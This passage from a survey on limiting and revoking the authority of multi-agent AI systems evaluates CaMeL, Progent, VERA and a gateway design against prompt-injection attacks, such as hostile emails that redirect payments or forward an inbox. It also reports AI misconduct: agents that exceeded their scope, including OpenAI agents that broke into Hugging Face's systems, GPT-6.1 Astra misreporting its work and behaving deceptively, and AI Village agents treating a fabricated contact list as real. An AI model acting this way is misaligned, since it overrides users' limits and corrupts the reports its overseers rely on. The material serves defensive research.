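A chain of agents can also exceed its authority without any attack. In authority drift, rights become broader, longer-lived or harder to attribute as agents pass them on. According to Surapani and colleagues, this can happen wherever an agent starts sub-agents with their own memories and credentials.

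Rights can become broader when one part of a system translates them for another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an assistant send one summary to one person. The system records both limits correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail in general, so the mail service would deliver any message to anyone even though it checks the credential correctly.

Authority can also grow when an agent divides its work. Suppose the payment agent, which can spend 200 dollars in total, gives two bank-transfer agents a limit of 180 dollars each. Each has less authority than the payment agent, but together they can spend 360 dollars. The capability object described earlier would prevent this if both agents had to spend through it, but two macaroons by themselves would not.

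It is harder to tell whose rights were used when agents share an account, or when one agent serves several people without recording whom each task is for. Reid and colleagues add that a log may identify an agent that nobody has linked to a responsible person. Even a complete log may not show who was at fault, because harm can result from many steps that were each reasonable.

Rights last too long when an agent acts on an old approval or keeps information after losing access to the source. For example, an agent may send a queued email after Alice has withdrawn permission to send it.

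Summaries can cause drift too. If Alice approves a $180 payment to vendor 417, and an agent summarises this as "Alice has approved vendor 417", the next agent may take it as permission for other payments. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each such statement to the original evidence and a record of what its source had the right to approve.

Agents can hold on to such a mistake for days, as they did in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work together online. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in 2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The incident involved no permissions, but an approval that Alice never gave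 could enter the record in the same way.

### Revoking authority during a task

Suppose Alice withdraws the payment agent's grant while the agent is working through ten invoices. If the system checked the grant only when the task began, the agent will still pay the remaining invoices. Reid and colleagues therefore say that a revocation has to interrupt agents in the middle of a task, including any sub-agents working under the same grant.

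What an interruption can achieve depends on how far each payment has got. Zhou and Zhang's analysis of revocation gives these results for Alice's payments:

| State of the payment | What revocation can do |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't sent the order | Stop it, if the system checks the grant again before sending |
| The bank has the order but hasn't paid | Nothing, unless the bank also agrees to cancel it |
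| The connection failed, and the outcome is unknown | Prevent a second attempt, but not show whether the first one succeeded |
| The bank has paid | Nothing; Alice has to ask for a refund |

When the outcome is unknown, the system should count the 180 dollars as possibly spent until the bank confirms what happened. Otherwise another agent might use the same allowance. If Alice's grant is still in force and the agent tries again, using the same identifier for both attempts lets the bank recognise the repeat. Zhou and Zhang warn that this is less reliable with AI agents than with ordinary programs. After a failed connection, an agent may split the payment in two or try a different tool, and the bank may treat the new attempt as a separate payment.

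### Withdrawing one grant from a shared agent

Alice also has to know which agents should stop. Suppose her email agent and bookkeeping agent both allow a document reader to open invoices, and the reader allows a translation agent to do the same:

```
Alice → email agent       → document reader → translation agent
Alice → bookkeeping agent → document reader
```

If Alice withdraws only the email agent's grant to the reader, the reader and the translation agent should keep the access they have from the bookkeeping agent. A system that stops everything below a withdrawn grant would stop both agents and disrupt the bookkeeping.

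Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for such cases. They treat the agents as points in a graph *G* and each grant as an arrow, or edge, from one agent to another. Let reach(*G*) be all the agents with at least one unbroken path of valid grants from a trusted starting point, here Alice. Withdrawing the grant *e* should then remove authority from these agents:

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

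Withdrawing a grant removes access from the agents that had a path before and have none afterwards. In Alice's case, all four agents still have a path after the withdrawal, so none of them loses access. A computer can identify the agents that would lose access by searching the graph twice, once with the grant and once without it.

The system has to apply the rule to simultaneous withdrawals together. If Alice withdraws both grants to the document reader, the reader and the translation agent lose their access. If the system calculated the effect of each withdrawal separately, neither withdrawal would remove anyone, and both agents would keep running.

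A system can also stop too few agents if the chain crosses between companies. If the translation agent belongs to another company and the first company's software can cancel grants only within its own domain, the agent may keep running after it loses its last valid path. VERA uses signed records of grants and withdrawals so that each company can check which grants are still valid without asking a central server, but the check accounts only for withdrawals the company has received.

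Liu and colleagues tested VERA in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and 13 of these included an agent with more than one source of authority. In simulated withdrawals, there were 320 cases in which a shared agent still had another valid grant. VERA preserved the agent's authority in all of them, while the rule of stopping everything below the withdrawn grant revoked it. In randomly generated graphs, that rule wrongly stopped an average of 5.9 agents in one set with 100 agents per graph and 79.7 in one set with 2,000. The researchers present the random graphs as stress tests, so these averages don't show how much disruption real systems would suffer.

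VERA assumes that any one valid path is enough. It would need a different rule for a payment that requires approval from both the email agent and the bookkeeping agent. VERA is also unsuitable if Alice thinks an attacker has taken over the document reader, because she would then want to withdraw every grant the reader has.

Liu and colleagues don't cover how a withdrawal reaches agents that are already running. Suppose the document reader is halfway through a job for the email agent when Alice withdraws the grant behind that job. The document reader still has access through the bookkeeping agent, so VERA correctly leaves it authorised. But it should abandon the email agent's job, and for that the system must also record which grant each job depends on.

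## Enforcing the limits outside the model

Alice can write "pay only vendor 417, and at most 200 dollars" in her payment agent's instructions, or she can have a separate program refuse every other payment. The program still enforces these limits if the model misreads its instructions or obeys a stranger's email. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes the same distinction about approvals. A model can ignore an instruction to always ask before deleting anything, but it can't bypass an approval required by the software that carries out the deletion.

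Developers still write many limits as instructions to the model. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to proceed on reasonable, reversible assumptions. The prompts also tell it to stop and ask when the scope of the task changes substantially, and to check in before irreversible actions. Such prompts may prevent mistakes, but they leave the model to judge whether the scope has changed or a step is irreversible.

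### How reliably models keep to their scope

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it behaved deceptively more often than the earlier model. It was also less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

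The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a test of this. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. GPT-6 Astra's good result on OpenAI's test therefore didn't predict its result in the institute's simulations, or how the next version would behave.

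OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

Attackers make the problem worse. Muruaga cites a contest with 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Even at the lowest rate, someone who sent Alice's agent 200 different messages could expect about one to work.

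### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan. A second model extracts facts from emails and other untrusted text, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

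Suppose Alice asks for payment of the latest invoice from vendor 417, up to 200 dollars. The plan could look like this:

```
email  = find_latest_email(from = vendor_417)
amount = second_model("What is the total?", email)
pay(payee = vendor_417, amount = amount)
```

Before the last line, the interpreter compares the source of each value with the policy:

| Value | Where it came from | What the policy requires |
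|---|---|---|
| Vendor 417 | Alice's request | The payee comes from Alice's request. |
| 180 dollars | An email | An amount taken from an email is at most 200 dollars. |

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to pay vendor 902 and forward a bank statement. The instruction may mislead the second model, but that model can't send anything, and the plan has no step for forwarding statements. The interpreter blocks the payment if the second model returns an amount of 5,000 dollars, but allows it if the model returns 199 dollars.

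The interpreter's records resemble the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues used against confused deputies. Unlike tokens, they identify where information came from. If Alice's email agent and payment agent run separately, the email agent has to send these records with the invoice. Otherwise the payment agent receives "180 dollars" with no sign that a stranger supplied the number.

Planning in advance also rules out some useful tasks. If Alice tells her agent to "do what the vendor's email asks", the steps are only in the email, so a planner that never reads it can't include them in the plan.

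### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this harder kind. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent has to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In one of those emails, an attacker tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

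Progent places a checker between the agent and its tools. Each of the checker's rules names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, the values the agent supplies with the call. A rule for Alice's payment agent could allow `pay` only if the vendor is 417 and the amount is at most 200. The checker refuses any call that no rule allows and sends the agent an error message, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

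A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the example, the rules develop as follows:

| What the agent has just done | Proposed change to the rules | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Received the request | Allow a search for the one email | First set of rules |
| Read the to-do list | Also allow reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack account and posting to Slack | Needs approval |
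| Looked up the Slack account | Allow posts to that account only | Takes effect at once |
| Read the emails, including the attacker's | None, or permission to send email if the attacker has fooled the model | Permission to send email needs approval |

Progent uses an SMT solver, not the language model, to decide which rule changes need approval. An SMT solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Here it checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. If Alice's limit falls from 200 dollars to 150, they wouldn't, so the change takes effect automatically. If it rises to 250, the new rules would allow a payment of 220 dollars, so the change is an expansion and needs approval. Even an attacker who controls every proposal therefore can't widen the rules without approval.

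Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace, and plants prompt injections in the material they read. It measures how often the attacks succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB). Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as useful on both.

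The guarantee depends on whoever approves the expansions. When the agent requests permission to send email, that person has to work out whether the request comes from the to-do list or from the attacker, and both reach the agent as text that a tool returned. Progent can also approve every expansion automatically, which removes the protection, or refuse them all, which keeps the agent from finishing tasks like the example.

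Another weakness is that a rule permitting payments of up to 200 dollars applies to each call separately, so it would allow repeated payments of 180 dollars. A macaroon has the same weakness. The language model could propose removing the rule after the first payment, and that change would take effect immediately, but Alice would be relying on the model to propose it.

### Bounded Agents: checking earlier actions

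Two permitted actions can together have a result that Alice would forbid. Suppose the payment agent may read her bank statement to confirm that a payment went out, and may email vendors to notify them. A stranger's message leads the agent to read the statement and paste it into an email. Alice permitted both steps, so a system that checks each one separately would allow them.

Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain, keeps a history of the session and a list of combinations of actions that must not occur in it. If the list pairs "read confidential data" with "send to an outsider", a gateway between the agents and their tools blocks the email once any agent in the session has read the statement. The gateway would also block a harmless confirmation to the vendor, because it compares types of action and doesn't examine the message's contents.

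An attacker may try to avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step. For example, the agent could read the statement, copy it into a document and then send the document within the organisation. No two of these steps form a forbidden pair, so the design can also forbid longer ordered sequences, such as reading, then writing, then sending internally.

A scope in this design has four parts: the permitted resources *R*, the permitted types of action *A*, the permitted classes of data *D*, and the forbidden combinations *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope that belongs to the second agent's role:

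(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The second agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both the first agent's scope and its own role allow, and it must follow every prohibition in either. If the payment agent may read invoices and pay, and a bank-transfer agent's role is to pay and print receipts, the bank-transfer agent can only pay. Budgets also pass down the chain. They limit computing costs and the number of further delegations and irreversible actions, among other things, and whatever the first agent has already used counts against the second agent's budget.

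For every tool call, the gateway makes six checks and refuses the call if any of them fails:

| Check | What it requires | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent belongs to the recorded delegation chain. | The request comes from the payment agent that Alice authorised. |
| Scope | The action is within the agent's scope and budgets and completes no forbidden combination. | The agent may pay, and hasn't used up its one transfer. |
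| Context | The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy. | The agent can't replay a request from last week's session. |
| Approval | An action with a high impact has its own single-use approval. | Alice's approval of 180 dollars doesn't cover 190. |
| Evidence | The system can record the action before it happens. | If the log is unavailable, the agent can't pay. |
| Intent | The action fits the task declared at the start. | Paying the invoice doesn't involve deleting mail. |

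Muruaga proves that agents can't produce a forbidden outcome if the list contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. When an agent attempts the second action of the pair, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses. The proof assumes that the gateway handles requests one at a time, because otherwise two agents could each take one of the two actions at the same moment.

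He also proves that the resources an agent can affect never increase from one step of the chain to the next. But this result covers only a single chain, so it doesn't by itself prevent two bank-transfer agents from each spending the same allowance. Surapani and colleagues say the two main gaps that remain in the field are limits on such combined effects and enforcement while agents are running.

The evaluation covers 3,154 test instances. Some replay benchmark attacks and check only whether the gateway would refuse them. In others, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into a running AgentDojo task, after the agent's first legitimate call. This tests the gateway as if the attacker had already taken over the model.

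| Test | Attacks that succeeded without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent benchmark, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent benchmark, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB benchmark, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| ASB benchmark, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, sending out data or money | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

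The remaining instances include 949 AgentDojo runs that measured how often agents still completed the user's task. The completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person giving that approval. The drops were larger than most in the simulated bank, where completion fell from 68.8 per cent to 50.0 per cent with refusal and 58.8 per cent with simulated approval. Muruaga found that 99 per cent of the checks finished within 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle computer, excluding the time for the model and the network.

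Muruaga tested his own design and wrote the 23 attacks meant to bypass it. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and he presents no data from real use. The tests with inserted calls are still informative because they don't depend on whether a particular model resists injection. But they insert the attack at a fixed point, whereas a real attacker could spread it over many steps or adjust it after a refusal.

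### Who writes the policy?

All three designs need someone to decide what the agent may do. Alice knows what she wants but may not know which tools her agents need or what each one can do. Instead of deciding in advance, she can answer permission requests as they come up, but Bucci and colleagues expect this to lead to approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them.

Shi and colleagues found that only 6 per cent of changes to Progent's rules needed approval in their AgentDojo tests, and they conclude that the burden on users is low. That figure doesn't measure how carefully people would answer. Muruaga simulated the approvals in his tests, so his results don't measure user fatigue either. Zhou and Zhang describe several attempts to ask less often. Janus applies a user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user.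 Prudentia takes the policy into account while planning, so the agent can choose steps that need no approval.

Administrators can write rules once for many users. Muruaga's procedure has them sort tools into types of action, list the outcomes they want to prevent, and derive the forbidden combinations. The settings he tested each needed three to nine forbidden pairs and at most eight longer sequences. But when he removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, successful data theft rose from 0 to 39.9 per cent. Mislabelled tools can also get past the rules. Two of the tools that got through in the ASB tests exported data, but Muruaga's classifier had labelled them as writing data, so the ban on reading and then sending didn't apply.

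Administrators could avoid some of this work by reusing existing rules, as Ibrahim and Li propose. But an assistant that inherits an employee's right to open documents can open far more than most tasks need, unless a separate limit restricts its access.

A language model can write a separate policy for each task, as in Progent, but an attacker may influence the policy if the model has already read the attacker's text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which a model predicts what the task will require before it sees any files or tool results. Ordinary software checks this prediction and turns it into an upper limit on authority for the whole task. When the agent later starts a sub-agent, it proposes how much authority to pass on, but the grant can't exceed the limit. An attacker's text in a file can't raise the limit, because the limit was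 set before the model read the file. However, the model may still have overestimated what the task requires.

MiniScope starts from the agent's plan and selects permissions that cover it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it uses the fact that some OAuth scopes contain others, then runs an integer program to find which remaining option has the lowest total weight, based on a table of weights. Suppose Alice's invoice is both in her mailbox and on a shared drive, and the available scopes are "read all mail" and "read all files". Either scope is enough, and neither contains the other. The choice depends on the weights, so somebody has to decide whether her mail is more sensitive than her files.

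The minimum permissions for a plan can exceed what the task requires. If the task calls for one payment but a stranger's email persuades the agent to plan a second, the permissions for the plan will cover both. According to Zhou and Zhang, MiniScope does keep reusable credentials away from the agent, so a deceived agent can't reveal them.

| Author | What the author knows | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
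| User | What she wants done | Approving requests without reading them |
| Administrator | The organisation's rules and the available tools | Grants that are wider than the task, or a missing prohibition |
| Model, before it reads untrusted text | The user's request | Guessing wrongly what the task will need |
| Model, while it works | The request and what it has found | Following an attacker's text when it proposes new permissions |

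For Alice's invoice, it seems best to divide the rule-setting between Alice, the agent's developers and a model. Alice can set the vendor and the 200-dollar amount, because they are easy to state and she will recognise a mistake. The developers can set which tools the agent may use, because they know what the payment requires. The model can then narrow the rules further for each invoice. Requests to expand the rules should go to Alice, and they should be rare enough for her to read them.

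### Outside tests and real use

Outsiders have tested these defences very little. Muruaga compared his own design with Progent on the simulated bank and office, using hand-written rules for Progent. Both stopped every attack. Progent completed 59.7 per cent of users' tasks in the bank and 88.5 per cent in the office, against 58.8 and 86.7 per cent for his design. This gives Progent some outside support, since Muruaga had a competing system. But he tested an earlier version of Progent, which did not yet use a solver to check whether a change widens the rules.

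An outside review, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), criticises that version because hostile text in a tool's output could lead it to loosen its rules. The solver now blocks such a change unless someone approves it. The review also objects that people make mistakes writing rules by hand, and that Progent checks only tool calls. An attacker could still get the agent to tell Alice something false, because a reply to her isn't a tool call.

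Progent's designers have connected it to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two common frameworks for building agents, but this shows only that it can work with them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of several agent frameworks, which let developers choose an agent's tools but don't check by default whether each call is authorised. A developer who gives Alice's agent a payment tool in one of these frameworks therefore has to add checks on the vendor and the limit separately.

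A checker also has to interpret calls to the tools it controls. This is easy for a `pay` call, where the amount is a number that can be compared with a limit. It is harder for coding agents, which usually have a tool that runs any command the model writes, because a short command can start a program with many effects. Operating-system sandboxes suit such tools better because they restrict what the program does when it runs.

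### Harmful acts within the rules

None of these designs detects a forged invoice for 180 dollars in the name of vendor 417. CaMeL allows the payment because the payee comes from Alice's request and the amount is under her limit. Progent's rule also allows the call. Muruaga's gateway allows it because the type of action is permitted and fits the declared task. A list of forbidden combinations doesn't help either, because the agent has to read an invoice before it pays. If the list forbids that combination, the design lets the declared task override the ban.

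In the InjecAgent tests, 60.4 per cent of the attacks that cause harm directly got past the gateway, because each needed only one action and that action was within the agent's scope. In 14 of the 18 successful attacks in the AgentDojo tests with inserted calls, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. Muruaga doesn't regard these attacks as a core limitation, since his design leaves the details of individual calls to other mechanisms. They are the main danger for Alice, because her payment agent's job is to make payments.

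A rule on the details would help only if the system had something reliable to compare them with. Requiring each invoice to match an order that Alice placed would stop the forgery if she had ordered nothing, but a real vendor could still bill her for goods that never arrived.

The comparison data can itself be false. Alice's bookkeeping agent is allowed to edit the vendor list, which includes bank details. Suppose that on Monday a stranger emails the agent asking it to change the account number for vendor 417, a request real vendors sometimes make, and it does. On Friday the payment agent pays a genuine invoice from that vendor, and the money goes to the stranger. Both agents acted within their scopes. A rule against paying a vendor after changing its bank details could stop this within one session, but Muruaga's gateway starts a new history for each session, so it allows attacks that are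 split across two.

Alice could require her own approval for any change to a vendor's bank details. The approval request would have to show her the old and new account numbers and the email that prompted the change, all taken from the system's records rather than the agent's summary. She could then call the vendor, on a number she already had, before approving the change.
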